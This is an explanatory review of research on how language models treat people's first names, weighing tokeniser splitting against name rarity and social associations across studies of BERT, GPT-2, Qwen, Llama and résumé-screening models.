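The names also affected tasks unrelated to politics. Shwartz and colleagues gave models short passages about two people, asked a question, and then swapped the names. One version of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, changed its answer after 9.8% of the swaps on average, but after 34.6% of those involving *Hillary*.

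Frequency cannot explain these results, because if rarer names were simply more negative, Donald should have been one of the most pleasant. Splitting is also an unlikely cause, because tokenisers usually keep such common names whole. What people wrote about a name's most famous bearer is a much better explanation, but it does not account for every case. Alice had the most negative text in GPT-2 XL, and Johnny was in the top ten for five of the eight models, yet neither name has an equally obvious person behind it.

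The study does not contradict the correlation in BERT. Nearly all its names were common, so it could not have detected a penalty for rare ones. Donald, Hillary and Bernie are also mostly White people's names, and Wolfe and Caliskan left such names out of their calculation. Both effects could exist at once, since a model might have vague, slightly unfavourable associations with names that rarely appear in its training data, and specific ones, good or bad, with names that appear often in the news.

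### Newer models

According to *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020), association scores are a poor guide to bias in applications. The 2025 and 2026 studies of name frequency mostly test models' choices instead.

In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked models which of two first names they preferred, using 50 versions of the question and showing each pair in both orders. The names were the 100 most common for each sex in the 2020 US census. The table shows how often models preferred the name that ranked higher on each measure.

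| The name is more common among | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5 Mini | Qwen 3.5 35B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole population | 49% | 51% | 45% | 50% |
| Babies born in 2020 | 75% | 65% | 67% | 75% |
| Babies born in 1960 | 34% | 42% | 34% | 37% |

The number of people with a name had no significant effect, but how fashionable the name was had a large one. Researchers who measure popularity by recent births could therefore easily mistake a preference for modern names for a preference for common ones.

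The preference for popular names that Bhetwal and colleagues found also needs careful interpretation. It ranged from almost nonexistent in a Llama model to clear in Microsoft's Phi-3.5. The order of the names had a far larger effect, with the odds of choosing the first name over the second ranging from 2.5 to 1 up to 22 to 1. Choosing a name also does not always indicate positive sentiment, since one of the sentences that the models had to complete was about a person who "recently got in a fight with a spouse".

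Lyu and colleagues found that most models showed no significant relation between a Chinese name's online popularity and how often they picked it from a list. The exception was ChatGLM-2, which favoured popular names in every version of the test.

These three studies used fairly common names and did not measure sentiment, so they cannot show whether current models associate rare names with unpleasant words. Nayeem and Rafiei's matched pairs come closer to testing this, but in a medical prompt, single-token names were more strongly associated with words like *worried* and *ill*, the opposite of what a general link between split names and negative words would produce.

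## Do models treat people with split names differently?

Two studies have compared single-token names directly with split ones. An and Rudinger tested the answers of three older models, and Nayeem and Rafiei mainly examined the middle layers of newer ones. Both found differences, but neither found that models consistently treat people with split names worse. Several other studies compare common names with rare ones but do not separate the effect of rarity from that of splitting.

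### Questions about everyday situations

An and Rudinger used Social IQa, a collection of multiple-choice questions about social situations. In one question, Kai makes a wish and truly believes it will come true, and the model has to say whether Kai is cynical, wishful or believing. The names are interchangeable, so a model should give the same answer if Kai is replaced with Nancy or Nichelle.

Each question has only two wrong answers, which is too few to show what a model associates with a name. The researchers therefore generated many more wrong answers with a method from *SODAPOP* (2022). The method hides up to three tokens of the correct answer and has a language model fill the gaps with other plausible words, so "a believing person" might become "a violent person". They turned 50 questions into about 4.8 million new ones.

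They then calculated each word's success rate for each name, which is how often wrong answers containing the word misled the model when the question was about that name. For Nichelle, they generated 5,457 wrong answers containing *violent*, and the model chose 183 of them over the correct answer, a success rate of 3.35% (the paper prints 3.28%). They repeated this for 736 words, which gave each name a list of 736 success rates, called its success-rate vector.

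The researchers sorted 686 names into 24 groups by race, sex and whether BERT's tokeniser turns the name into one, two or three tokens. Each group has 30 names, except for Asian names with three tokens, which include 7 men's names and 19 women's names. Before the test, the researchers trained BERT on questions from Social IQa. It then answered 60.5% of new ones correctly, compared with about 33% for guessing.

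To find out whether BERT treats two groups of names differently, they tried to tell the groups apart by their success-rate vectors:

1. They picked three names at random from each group and averaged their vectors to get a centre for the group.
2. They assigned every name to the group with the nearer centre.
3. They calculated the share of names that they had assigned correctly.
4. They shuffled the names between the two groups 10,000 times and repeated the procedure, to see how often random groups did as well.

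If BERT treated the two groups alike, about half of the assignments would be correct. (The expected share is nearer 55% for two groups of 30, because the names that make up a centre naturally lie close to it. The shuffled groups have the same advantage, so the significance test allows for this.)

For nearly every pair of groups, the test assigned almost all names to the correct group. It perfectly separated single-token Black women's names from single-token White women's names, so race made a difference even when the number of tokens was the same. The number of tokens also made a difference when race and gender were the same, for example between Black women's names with one token and those with three. In one of the few exceptions, the test could not distinguish single-token Asian men's names from single-token Asian women's names.

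RoBERTa and GPT-2 showed the same pattern less strongly. An and Rudinger suggest that the models' different tokenisers and training may explain this. They give the example of *Nancy*, which BERT keeps whole while RoBERTa and GPT-2 split it into *N* and *ancy*. RoBERTa's and GPT-2's tokenisers split *Nancy* this way at the start of a text, but the name probably has its own token after a space. If the researchers tokenised all the names without a preceding space when sorting them, some of the "split" names were single tokens for RoBERTa and GPT-2 in the middle of sentences, which would blur the difference between the groups.

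### Different, but not necessarily worse

Many small differences can together produce near-perfect separation. Suppose the average success rates of two groups of names differ by half a standard deviation for each of the 736 words, and the words vary independently. Any one word would then identify a name's group correctly only 60% of the time, but all 736 together would do so more than 99% of the time. Real success rates are not independent, so the exact figures would differ, but the test measures how consistent a difference is, not how large.

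The accuracy also doesn't show the direction of the difference, since it would be the same whether BERT more readily chose *violent* for people with split names or for people with single-token names. An and Rudinger do not report that split names attract more negative words in general, so their result is evidence of different treatment but not yet of harm.

The study also did not control for how often each name occurs in the training text. It compared groups of names that differ in only one of race, sex and number of tokens, but each group included names of any corpus frequency. Names of similar frequency had somewhat similar success-rate vectors, so when BERT treats single-token and split names differently, the cause could be rarity.

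Comparing names split into two pieces with names split into three is more informative, because the two sets were about equally frequent overall. Almost every pair of groups separated well, presumably including most pairs of two-piece and three-piece groups, where rarity is a less likely explanation. This is the study's best evidence that splitting itself has an effect. However, three-piece names also tend to be longer, and some may share endings or other pieces, so the number of pieces is not the only difference.

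### Retraining on swapped names

An and Rudinger also tried to remove the differences. They made copies of Social IQa's training questions and replaced the names with random ones from their groups, so that every race, sex and number of tokens appeared equally often. This made the training data 16 times as large. They then trained BERT on the new questions, which should have taught it that the correct answer doesn't depend on the name.

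After retraining on balanced questions, the groups remained almost as easy to separate. The researchers conclude that BERT acquires the differences mostly in its original training on general text, and that retraining does not easily override them. This is plausible, but the test can detect very small differences, which makes it a poor measure of improvement. The separation could have stayed near 100% if retraining had halved every difference between two groups and also reduced the random variation between names.

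Swapping names in the training data has worked in another study, which measured bias differently. In *Counter-GAP*, Xie, Kocijan and colleagues (2023) tested whether models could work out which person a pronoun refers to in 1,002 passages from fiction. They made four versions of each passage, exchanging names within one sex or between the sexes, and counted how often a model's answer changed from right to wrong or the reverse. For the smaller BERT model, this happened in 16.0% of comparisons within one sex and 20.8% between the sexes. Only the difference of 4.8 percentage points counts as gender bias, since the rest comes from changing the name, regardless of sex.

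The difference fell to 1.85 points after training with men's and women's names and other gendered words swapped. In the best of the four models, it fell from 1.5 points to 0.15, which was no longer statistically significant. Xie and colleagues did not study splitting, but a researcher could use their method to do so by counting how often an answer changes when a split name replaces a single-token name, and subtracting how often it changes when one single-token name replaces another.

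### Common and rare names

Jeoung, Diesner and Kilicoglu (2023), in *Examining the Causal Effect of First Names on Language Models*, also used Social IQa but chose names by frequency. They put the 200 most common and the 200 rarest names from US birth records into the same questions and tested BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. After they trained the models on Social IQa, accuracy was practically the same for common and rare names.

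There was a small difference in how consistent the answers were. If n₁, n₂ and n₃ are the numbers of names that lead a model to each of the three answers, and N is the total number of names, the measure of agreement is

agreement = [n₁(n₁ − 1) + n₂(n₂ − 1) + n₃(n₃ − 1)] / [N(N − 1)]

Agreement is the probability that two names chosen at random lead to the same answer. It was 1.3% higher for common names than for rare ones in GPT-2, 2.2% higher in BERT and 1.2% higher in RoBERTa. All three differences were statistically significant but small. For example, suppose 180 of 200 common names lead to the first answer, 15 to the second and 5 to the third, which gives an agreement of 81.5%. If 200 rare names divide into 178, 16 and 6, their agreement is 79.8%. This gap is about as large as BERT's, and it comes from only two names in 200 leading to a different answer.

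Training on Social IQa does not seem to have caused the difference, which stayed roughly constant throughout training in BERT and GPT-2. This training could have made the models less reliable with rare names, because about 97% of the names in the training questions come from the most common tenth of US names.

The study cannot show whether rarity or splitting is responsible, because the rare names are also split. A model might also give unusual answers to some questions because it does not process some of the rare names as first names. For example, *Leuven* is also a Belgian city, and *Navajo* is also the name of a people. The difference might have been even smaller with rare names that are more recognizable as first names.

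### Matched pairs in newer models

Nayeem and Rafiei came closest to isolating the effect of splitting. They built 200 matched pairs, each with one name that is a single token in Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Ministral 3 and another that all three split into two or three pieces. Both names in a pair belong mostly to the same sex and the same racial or ethnic group. Each of the eight groups supplied 25 pairs. To choose them, the researchers added up the differences between possible partners:

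mismatch = |difference in log count| + 0.25 × |difference in length| + 1.5 × |difference in racial share| + 1.5 × |difference in gender share| + 0.25 if the first letters differ

A name's racial share is the proportion of people with that name who belong to its main racial group, and its gender share is the proportion who belong to its main sex. The researchers kept the pairs with the lowest totals in each group.

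The names are again matched by how many Florida voters have them and not by corpus frequency, which is a serious flaw. If two names are equally common among Florida voters but three tokenisers keep one whole and split the other, the unsplit name is very probably more frequent in text. Choosing pairs this way therefore almost guarantees that the two names differ in corpus frequency.

Each prompt gave the models a short description, followed by the unfinished sentence "In one adjective, [name] seems". The description was of a fellowship applicant, a candidate for a software internship, a patient with chest discomfort or a small business asking for a loan. Each description had a strong, a borderline and a weak version. Both names in a pair appeared with the same descriptions.

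The researchers did not wait for the model to write an adjective. They took its internal vector at a middle layer and converted it into probabilities for a short list of adjectives, in effect treating that layer as the last. They then combined the probabilities into a score:

score = sum over the adjectives of (probability × weight)

The weights come from SentiWordNet, a database that rates how positive or negative words are. For the fellowship, *excellent* has a weight of 5.00, *competent* 2.92, *promising* 0.94, *weak* −0.89 and *inadequate* −2.81. For the patient, the researchers reversed the signs, so that words of concern such as *worried* (4.06) and *ill* (2.88) raise the score and *healthy* (−2.88) lowers it. Some weights are questionable. *Outstanding*, for example, has a weight of only 2.03, less than *competent*, though most people would consider it higher praise.

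The study used half of the pairs to choose the adjectives and one layer for each model, then measured the gaps on the other half. A positive number in the table means a higher score for the single-token name. The last column shows the same score computed at the model's output, where the model predicts the next word.

| Task | Middle layers, average | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-3-3B | Output, average |
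|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fellowship | .131 | .366 | .026 | .001 | −.027 |
| Hiring | .072 | .200 | .013 | .004 | −.100 |
| Clinical concern | .059 | .170 | .004 | .004 | −.213 |
| Lending | .051 | .154 | .002 | −.003 | .081 |

The average gaps in the middle layers are small. For the fellowship task, the average gap is .13, which is how much the score would rise if 3.4 percentage points of probability moved from *weak* to *competent*.

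Almost all of each average comes from Qwen. For the fellowship, Qwen scores .366 and the other two models score .026 or less, so Qwen contributes 93% of the total and the average of .131 describes the three models poorly. For lending, the other two models nearly cancel each other out. Llama's gaps are tiny but statistically distinguishable from zero in all four tasks. Ministral's are positive for hiring and clinical concern, indistinguishable from zero for the fellowship and slightly negative for lending. The models' scores are not strictly comparable, since a middle layer in one model may produce much more decisive probabilities than a middle layer in another.

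The average gap is positive in each of the eight groups for all four tasks, so it does not come from comparing White people's names with Black people's. Black names have the largest gap of the four racial and ethnic groups in every task. For the fellowship, for example, their gap is .179, compared with .111 for White names. But each figure comes from only 25 pairs and the uncertainty ranges overlap widely, so this is weak evidence that splitting matters more for Black names.

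The gaps also carry over to new names. Nayeem and Rafiei used the gaps in the first half of the pairs to predict those in the second half, with an average error of .0094. Shuffling the predictions between tasks and levels of evidence typically raised the error to .0364. So the gaps are not due to a few unusual names. But this does not help identify their cause, because a difference in corpus frequency would also carry over to new pairs.

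### From the middle layers to the output

Later layers can strengthen, weaken or reverse a gap found in a middle layer, and the model's next word depends on the final result. At the output, the average gap for the fellowship was indistinguishable from zero, and the gaps for hiring and clinical concern had reversed. The models gave slightly higher probabilities to favourable adjectives for job applicants with split names, and to adjectives of concern for patients with split names. Single-token names still scored higher only in lending.

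Extending the comparison to eight models makes the reversal clearer. The table below shows how many gave one kind of name a higher score by a statistically significant margin.

| Task | Middle layer: single-token higher | Middle layer: split higher | Output: single-token higher | Output: split higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fellowship | 7 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Hiring | 5 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Clinical concern | 5 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
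| Lending | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

In the middle layers, single-token names scored higher in 20 of the 32 combinations of model and task, and split names in 4. At the output, split names scored higher more often. If the adjectives at the output indicate how a model would treat people, a split name would slightly help an applicant for a job or fellowship in most of these models.

The choice of layer also affects the result. Nayeem and Rafiei selected each model's layer mainly for the strength of its signal across the four tasks. They used separate names to do this, so they weren't simply fitting the test pairs, but the reported gaps still come from a layer where the signal is unusually strong. In the main experiment, they read Qwen at layer 18 and found a lending gap of .154. In the extension, they used layer 30 and a slightly different list of adjectives, and the gap was −.070, with a margin of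 error that includes zero.

Other versions of the same models also gave different results. With models of about 8 billion parameters from the same three families, the average fellowship gap fell from .131 to .013, while the gap for clinical concern rose from .059 to .160. The gap for clinical concern was 1.539 in the base version of Qwen3-4B, which had learned only to predict text, and −.056 in a version that Alibaba had trained further to act as an assistant, although both versions split names identically. The tokens a model receives evidently do not determine the size of the gap, or even which kind of name scores higher.

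### Pushing names along an internal direction

Nayeem and Rafiei then tested whether the associations they measured can influence a decision. They gave a model two matched names with the same description and asked it to choose one person, for example to receive a fellowship. They also calculated a direction inside the model from the vectors of unfavourable adjectives to those of favourable ones.

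While each model was running, the researchers added this direction to the vector of the single-token name and subtracted it from the vector of the split name. Then they did the reverse. The probability of choosing the single-token name was higher after the first edit than after the second, by 15.3 percentage points in Qwen, 15.5 in Llama and 9.4 in Ministral. This expected difference appeared for all 200 pairs in Qwen and Llama and for 195 of the 200 in Ministral. In Qwen and Llama, random directions, directions from unrelated tasks and directions with shuffled adjectives all had weaker effects. In Ministral, the intended direction clearly had a stronger effect than these alternatives only when they made the edit two layers earlier, at layer 8.

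This shows that the direction affects the model's choice and that, for these prompts, later layers use the information about competence. But the researchers moved the names along the direction themselves. They would probably have seen a similar shift with two single-token names, or with the same two names reversed, as in their second edit. The result therefore does not show that splitting a name moves it along this direction, or moves it far enough to change a choice.

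The comparison also removes the number that would answer that question, which is how often the model chooses each name without any edit. Suppose a model chooses the single-token name 53% of the time without an edit, 61% after the first edit and 45% after the second. The reported effect is 16 points. The effect would be the same for a model that had no preference between the names and moved from 50% to 58% after the first edit and 42% after the second. The unedited choices from the same prompts would be a much more direct test of whether models put people with split names at a disadvantage.

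### Name frequency in résumé screening

Wilson and Caliskan (2024) found in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* that name frequency can considerably change the result of a hiring test. They tested three models that turn a whole document into one vector. An employer could use such a model to find the résumés whose vectors are most similar to a job description's, and then invite those applicants to an interview.

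The researchers used 554 real résumés and 571 job descriptions in nine occupations. They put a first name and the surname Williams, which is about equally common among Black and White Americans, at the top of each résumé. For each job description, they selected the 10% of résumés with the highest cosine similarity to it and tested whether one group of names appeared significantly more often than another.

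The researchers chose 20 names each for Black men, Black women, White men and White women. In the first version, the White names were about 5.5 times as frequent as the Black men's names, since about 5.5 times as many Americans are White as Black. In the second version, they replaced the White names with other White names about as frequent as the Black ones. They counted names in Dolma, an open collection of 3.1 trillion tokens, because the training text of the underlying model, Mistral-7B, is not public.

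| White names | Tests favouring White names | Tests favouring Black names |
|---|---|---|
| About 5.5 times as frequent | 85.1% | 8.6% |
| About equally frequent | 22.2% | 51.9% |

Matching the frequencies reversed the result, from an apparent strong preference for White applicants to an apparent tendency to favour Black applicants. The percentages show how often differences were statistically significant, not how large they were. With so many résumés, even a small preference could be significant.

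The result supports an effect of frequency, but the names in the two versions also differ in how old-fashioned they sound and perhaps in the social class they suggest. The first version used names such as John and Joe, and the second used Daniel, Spencer, Bennie and Wilbert. The frequency counts also include uses of these words that aren't names, and the most frequent White women's names in the first version were May and Hope.

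Wilson and Caliskan did not report how many tokens each name has. The more frequent White names are probably also more often single tokens, so splitting could have contributed to the difference between the two versions. But splitting is unlikely to explain the differences between the three models, because all three come from Mistral-7B and presumably split names identically. Only one of them ever favoured Black names in the first version, and a different one was the only model that ever favoured women's names.

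Frequency cannot explain everything either. The researchers chose Black women's names that were about as frequent as the Black men's names, and the examples they print are rarer. Yet the models favoured the women's names in 66.7% of the tests and the men's in 14.8%. This looks more like an effect of the names' social associations than of their frequency, although the two lists could also differ in their number of tokens.

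A model can work out which group a person probably belongs to even when the person's name is rare. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) compared language models with a standard statistical method that estimates people's race from their surname and address. The models did better at every level of surname frequency, though their advantage was larger for common surnames. If the same is true of first names, a model could apply a racial stereotype to someone whose name it has rarely seen.

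### Choosing between two names

Among these behavioural studies of frequency or popularity, only the forced-choice experiment by Bhetwal and colleagues also looked at the number of tokens, and they judged its effect only by eye. They ranked the names by how often each model chose them and plotted the average number of tokens along the ranking. Because the line was roughly flat, they left the number of tokens out of the regression they used to estimate the effects of popularity, race, age and sex.

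The study therefore gives no estimate of the effect of splitting and no margin of error. Opposite effects in different groups of names could also cancel out and produce a flat line. But the same kind of plot did show preferences for popular names and for White names, so an equally large effect of splitting would probably have been noticeable, at least among the fairly common names in the study.

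## Is it the splitting, the rarity or the social meaning?

The comparisons between real names all vary more than the number of tokens. How often a name occurs in text affects both whether the tokeniser splits it and how well the model learns it. It can also correlate with what people write about those who have the name. The effects of splitting, rarity and social meaning are therefore hard to separate, a problem statisticians call confounding.

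The explanations also overlap, since rarity may do part of its harm through splitting. Suppose a model rates an applicant 3 points lower if the name is rare and split, 1 point lower if it is rare but whole, and no lower if it is common but split. Rarity alone accounts for 1 point and splitting alone for none. The other 2 points require both, so it makes no sense to ask which one caused them. Names could well work like this, since in an experiment by Hofmann and colleagues, misleading splits hurt BERT's predictions only for words of low or medium frequency. A developer deciding whether to change a tokeniser can ask the simpler question of what would happen if the split changed and the text stayed the same. In this example, giving the rare name its own token would recover 2 of the 3 points.

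### Names with equal numbers of bearers

An and Rudinger compared names of any frequency, while Nayeem and Rafiei matched names by how many Florida voters have them. If two paired names are about equally common, similar in length, and have the same main racial group and sex, these properties can't explain much of any difference between them.

Comparing a single-token name with a split name that has the same number of bearers cannot rule out an effect of corpus frequency, because the single-token name very probably appears more often in text. If each name has 500 bearers, the single-token name might appear 40,000 times and the split name 4,000 times.

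When people write one name ten times as often as another with the same number of bearers, there is usually a reason. The more frequent name may belong to a celebrity or a character in a popular novel, double as a surname or a city, or be common in another country. Each of these reasons also affects what the text says about the name, so matching names by number of bearers can introduce a difference in social meaning as well as leave one in frequency. The small gaps that Nayeem and Rafiei found inside models could come from splitting, rarity or social meaning.

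Matching names on corpus frequency would be better, but few common names are split and few rare names are kept whole. Even with ordinary words, Garí Soler and colleagues could not match frequencies closely.

### Strings on either side of the cutoff

Lesci and colleagues avoided this problem by using the arbitrary cutoff in a tokeniser's ranking of candidates. With a vocabulary of 32,000, the candidate in place 31,990 gets a token and the one in place 32,010 does not, although the two occur about equally often. The same logic lets education researchers compare students who just passed an exam with students who just failed it. The method is called a regression discontinuity design, and the study applied it in four steps:

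1. The researchers trained a BPE tokeniser until it had 320,000 tokens, which gave them a ranked list of candidates.
2. They kept the first 32,000 and trained a model from scratch with this vocabulary. (Published models were no use, because their developers rarely reveal which tokens would have come next.)
3. They ran the model on 10,000 new documents and recorded the log-probability that it gave each candidate string wherever the string occurred. For a string with its own token, this is the log-probability of that token. For a split string, it is the sum over the pieces.
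4. They took a window of 5,000 candidates around the cutoff and fitted a straight line with a jump in it:

average log-probability = α + β × rank/1000 + ψ × (1 if the string has a token, otherwise 0) + error

The coefficient β measures the gradual change from more to less frequent candidates, and ψ is the jump at the cutoff. If nothing else changes abruptly there, ψ is the effect of having a token. The tokeniser and the model learned from the same million documents, so a candidate's rank reflects its frequency in the model's own training text. This is an advantage over studies of names, which have had to rely on voter counts or reconstructed texts.

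In a model with 57 million parameters, the average log-probability was -7.72 (a probability of about 1 in 2,250) for strings just inside the vocabulary and -10.60 (about 1 in 40,000) for those just outside. The difference of 2.88 nats (units of the natural logarithm) means that having a token made a string more than 17 times as likely. With a WordPiece tokeniser, the difference was 2.51 nats, a factor of about 12.

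The effect was much smaller in larger models. At 850 million parameters, it was about 1 nat, or a factor of 2.7 in probability. Two of the study's results cast doubt on whether it would disappear in models as large as those behind current chatbots. The effect was about the same at 340 million parameters as at 850 million, and it did not keep shrinking as training went on. An untrained model that guesses evenly among 32,000 tokens gives a single token a probability of 1/32,000 and a sequence of two tokens 1/32,000², so the gap starts at ln 32,000, or 10.4 nats. In the smallest model, the gap fell steeply during the first 2,000 of 50,000 training steps and then slowly grew.

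### Why a perfect model would show no gap

Lesci and colleagues also prove that the jump would be zero if training always produced a perfect model, meaning one that gives every text its true probability. The tokeniser turns each text into exactly one sequence of tokens, and a perfect model gives that sequence the text's true probability, which depends on how people write, not on the tokeniser.

For example, suppose that *Emilee* is the next word 1 time in 10,000 in a given context. If the name has its own token, a perfect model gives that token a probability of 1/10,000. If the name is split, the model might give *Emi* a probability of 1/500 and then *lee* a probability of 1/20, which multiply to the same 1/10,000. Splitting the name removes nothing from the text, so any gap between the two probabilities in a real model comes from imperfect learning.

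The theorem is about prediction, and a model that predicts perfectly is not necessarily fair. Its predictions would match how people use even the rarest names, so neither splitting nor a lack of examples would distort its output. But it would also reproduce every association in what people write, including the prejudiced ones, so social meaning is the only one of the three explanations for name bias that would still apply.

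### From strings to people

The study measured how likely a model is to write a string, which is different from how it judges a person. A model that is unlikely to write *Emilee* might seldom give that name to a character in a story, or might replace it with *Emily*. That could be a representational harm if it happened mostly to the names of some groups. But the same model could rate an applicant called Emilee as highly as one called Emily, because the name is already in the résumé and the model doesn't have to predict it.

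The strings were also general vocabulary, including ordinary words and word fragments, and the study did not report names separately. The estimate applies most directly to strings near the cutoff, but *Emily* may be far inside it and a very rare name far outside. A BPE string just outside the cutoff lacks only its last merge, so it nearly always has exactly two pieces, whereas a rare name can have more. Lesci and colleagues think the estimate may extend beyond the window because the fitted line was almost flat.

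A researcher could apply the same design to names by replacing the log-probability with a rating of the person. The main difficulty would be finding enough names near the cutoff. Llama 3.1's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens contains 5,148 first names in their usual written form, or 4%. If names were spread evenly through the ranking, a window of 5,000 candidates would contain about 200 of them, some of which would also be ordinary words. That might be enough for one overall estimate but not for separate estimates by race and sex. The models would also have to be much larger, because one with 57 million parameters is unlikely to assess a job applicant well.

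### Splitting a familiar name at run time

Changing the tokens without retraining the model takes much less compute. A researcher can bypass the tokeniser and give the model *Emily* as *Em* and *ily*, for example, provided both pieces are in the vocabulary. This doesn't change the model's parameters or what it has learned about Emily, so neither the name's rarity nor what people have written about it can explain a change in the output.

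Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this to entire prompts in *Broken Tokens?*. They replaced the normal tokens with single characters, or with a split chosen at random from all the finer ones, and tested three models on 20 benchmarks. The table shows how much of its normal performance each model kept on average.

| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 93.4% | 90.8% |
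| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 73.1% | 62.0% |

The abstract gives figures only for Qwen. OLMo's accuracy on one set of difficult science questions fell from 77.0% to 39.6% with random splits. Still, the models that performed better with normal tokens lost less, and splitting one name is a far milder change than splitting a whole prompt. On some tasks, changing the splits even helped. Llama's accuracy at adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2% when the researchers grouped the digits from the right instead of the left.

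These results are evidence against the idea that splitting a name into subword tokens is enough to stop a model from processing it correctly. They are weaker evidence about bias, because a model can answer a question correctly and still associate a name with slightly less competence.

Zheng and colleagues also found that Llama 3.1 could recognise an unusually split word but often couldn't tell it from a misspelling, which matters for names. The model repeated such words correctly more than 90% of the time. But when it was shown a real misspelling next to a correctly spelled word with unusual tokens and asked which was misspelled, its accuracy was close to the 50% expected by chance. The version trained to act as an assistant scored 55.8%, and the base version, trained only to predict text, scored 48.2%. Base models also tended to continue unusually split text with garbled words such as "haviin",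 as if they were imitating the supposed mistakes.

If a model treats a split *Emily* as a misspelling, it may rate the applicant lower because the application looks careless. It could also treat the name as an unusual spelling, which may suggest a different social background. To test whether the effect is specific to names, a researcher could instead split an unrelated word in the same prompt, such as *applicant*. Only the additional effect of splitting *Emily* would be specific to names.

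The test is also limited because the model has seldom or never seen *Emily* in pieces, and no control can change that. The same is true of the country names that Kaplan and colleagues split. Lesci and colleagues rejected this kind of comparison for that reason. If splitting *Emily* changes the model's answer, the unfamiliar split may be the cause. If the answer stays the same, the model may have recognised a name it had already learned well, and *Emilee* could still be at a disadvantage because the model had to learn it from pieces. The reverse test, giving *Emilee* a single token, would require further training because the vocabulary contains no such token.

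This method can test whether splitting a familiar name is enough to change how a model treats someone. The researcher would have to choose the pieces carefully. *Train It and Forget It* (2025) compared texts for which a small change in tokens greatly altered a model's performance with texts for which even a large change had little effect. The sensitive texts showed more signs of tokens that had rarely appeared in training. A bad result for *Em* and *ily* might therefore be due to one poorly trained piece rather than the split itself.

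### When a whole token is worse than pieces

A model can learn a rare name poorly even when the name has its own token. In most current models, training on text improves a token's input embedding only when the token occurs. If *Emilee* had its own token and occurred 50 times, the model would have 50 chances to improve its embedding. The embeddings for *Emi* and *lee* are less specific to the name, but the model has learned them much better because those tokens also occur in other words.

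Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, searched for tokens that models had hardly seen. Many developers use weight decay, which shrinks a model's parameters slightly at each training step, so a token's row of parameters ends up close to zero if training rarely updates it. The researchers looked for such rows, or used a related measure for models with a different design. They then tested the 2% of tokens that looked least trained with prompts designed to make the model repeat them, and counted a token as under-trained if the model never gave it a probability of at least 1%.

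In most models, 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary failed this test. OLMo's training text is public, so the researchers could compare their measures with the number of times each token occurred in it. The two agreed closely, from the rarest tokens to the most common.

The main cause of under-trained tokens, apart from a large vocabulary, was a mismatch between the text used to train the tokeniser and the text used to train the model. GPT-NeoX and an early OLMo model have essentially the same tokeniser. GPT-NeoX was trained on the same collection of text as the tokeniser and had 10 confirmed under-trained tokens, while OLMo was trained on other text and had 178. GPT-2's vocabulary contains usernames such as *RandomRedditor*, which evidently appeared often enough on some website to become tokens. In the tokeniser of StarCoder2, a model for computer code, a single file of solutions to a word game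 produced several tokens, including a Swiss German word for a dialect.

A rare first name could get its own token in the same way, for example if one long document in the tokeniser's sample repeated it thousands of times. If the model's own training text then hardly contained the name, the model might not even be able to repeat it. For many under-trained tokens, OpenAI's models before GPT-4o produced a different word and then could not tell that word from the original. A person with such a name would be better off if the tokeniser split it.

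This probably affects few ordinary first names at present. The examples Land and Bartolo print are mostly usernames, pieces of code and fragments of long words in languages other than English. But later work suggests that the risk is greatest for the last tokens added to a vocabulary, which would include a moderately rare name. *MUTANT* (2025) compared two tokenisers that shared the first 90% of their vocabulary. The one that filled the rest in the usual way, with more words and pieces of words, had far more under-trained tokens than the one that filled it with combinations of several words. *From Where Words Come* (2026), a study of tokenisers for computer code, found that removing several thousand of the least-trained tokens would not lengthen the encoded text, because the tokenisers did not use them.

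Larger vocabularies can also make rare words harder to predict. Chung and Kim (2025), in *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training*, trained models on the same text with vocabularies of 24,000 to 196,000 tokens. With the largest vocabulary, the average loss (the negative log-probability of a word) was about 0.1 nats lower for the 2,500 most common words. For the rarest 20,000 words, the average loss rose from 11.18 to 13.40 nats, which means the model gave these words about a ninth of the probability. The same happened with a larger model and with three times as much text.

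This seems to contradict the jump at the cutoff, where having its own token made a string more likely. But Lesci and colleagues compared strings within one vocabulary, while Chung and Kim changed the whole vocabulary at once. A larger vocabulary could make rare words harder to predict, even if the model still finds strings that just make it into the vocabulary more likely than those that just miss it. Chung and Kim's rarest words may also be much rarer than the strings near the cutoff. There could be a frequency between the two below which splitting a name works better than giving it its own token, but neither study shows where it is.

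### What each comparison can separate

Models that differ only in their tokenisers come closest to the ideal test. Altıntaş and colleagues built their 14 models to differ only in this way. Each has about a billion parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens from the same text collection, and tokens shared between vocabularies started with the same embedding. *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (2026) uses these models to study general performance, and they would also suit a study of names.

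Such a study would need one set of names that tokeniser A keeps whole and tokeniser B splits, and another that both keep whole. Suppose the first set scores .40 on average in model A and .30 in model B, while the second scores .45 and .39. The second set scores .06 higher in model A even though both tokenisers keep its names whole. Subtracting this from the first set's difference of .10 leaves .04 as the estimated effect of splitting. Rarity and social meaning largely cancel out because each name appears in nearly the same training text for both models.

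They would not cancel out completely, because the models were trained on equal numbers of tokens, and a token covers more text in some tokenisers than in others. The model with Gemma 2's tokeniser was trained on 471 gigabytes of text, and the one with the tokeniser of Comma, another open model, on 278. The models are also small and have had no training as assistants, so they may not give meaningful ratings of people.

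The opposite comparison uses models with the same tokeniser but different training text. If they treat the same name differently, the split cannot be the reason, although the models may differ in more than their text. To separate rarity from social meaning, a researcher would have to change the contexts in which a name appears without changing how often it appears. One way is to pick two names with the same frequency and number of tokens, swap them throughout the training text and retrain the model. If the model's treatment of the names also switches, the difference comes from what people wrote about them. The scrambled Wikipedia used to test for frequency artefacts in association tests was similar in that it kept every word's count but removed all the meaning.

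| Comparison | What differs | What it can separate |
|---|---|---|
| Names with equal numbers of bearers | Tokens, corpus frequency and what the text says | None of the three explanations from the others |
| Rare and common single-token names | Corpus frequency and what the text says | Splitting from the other two |
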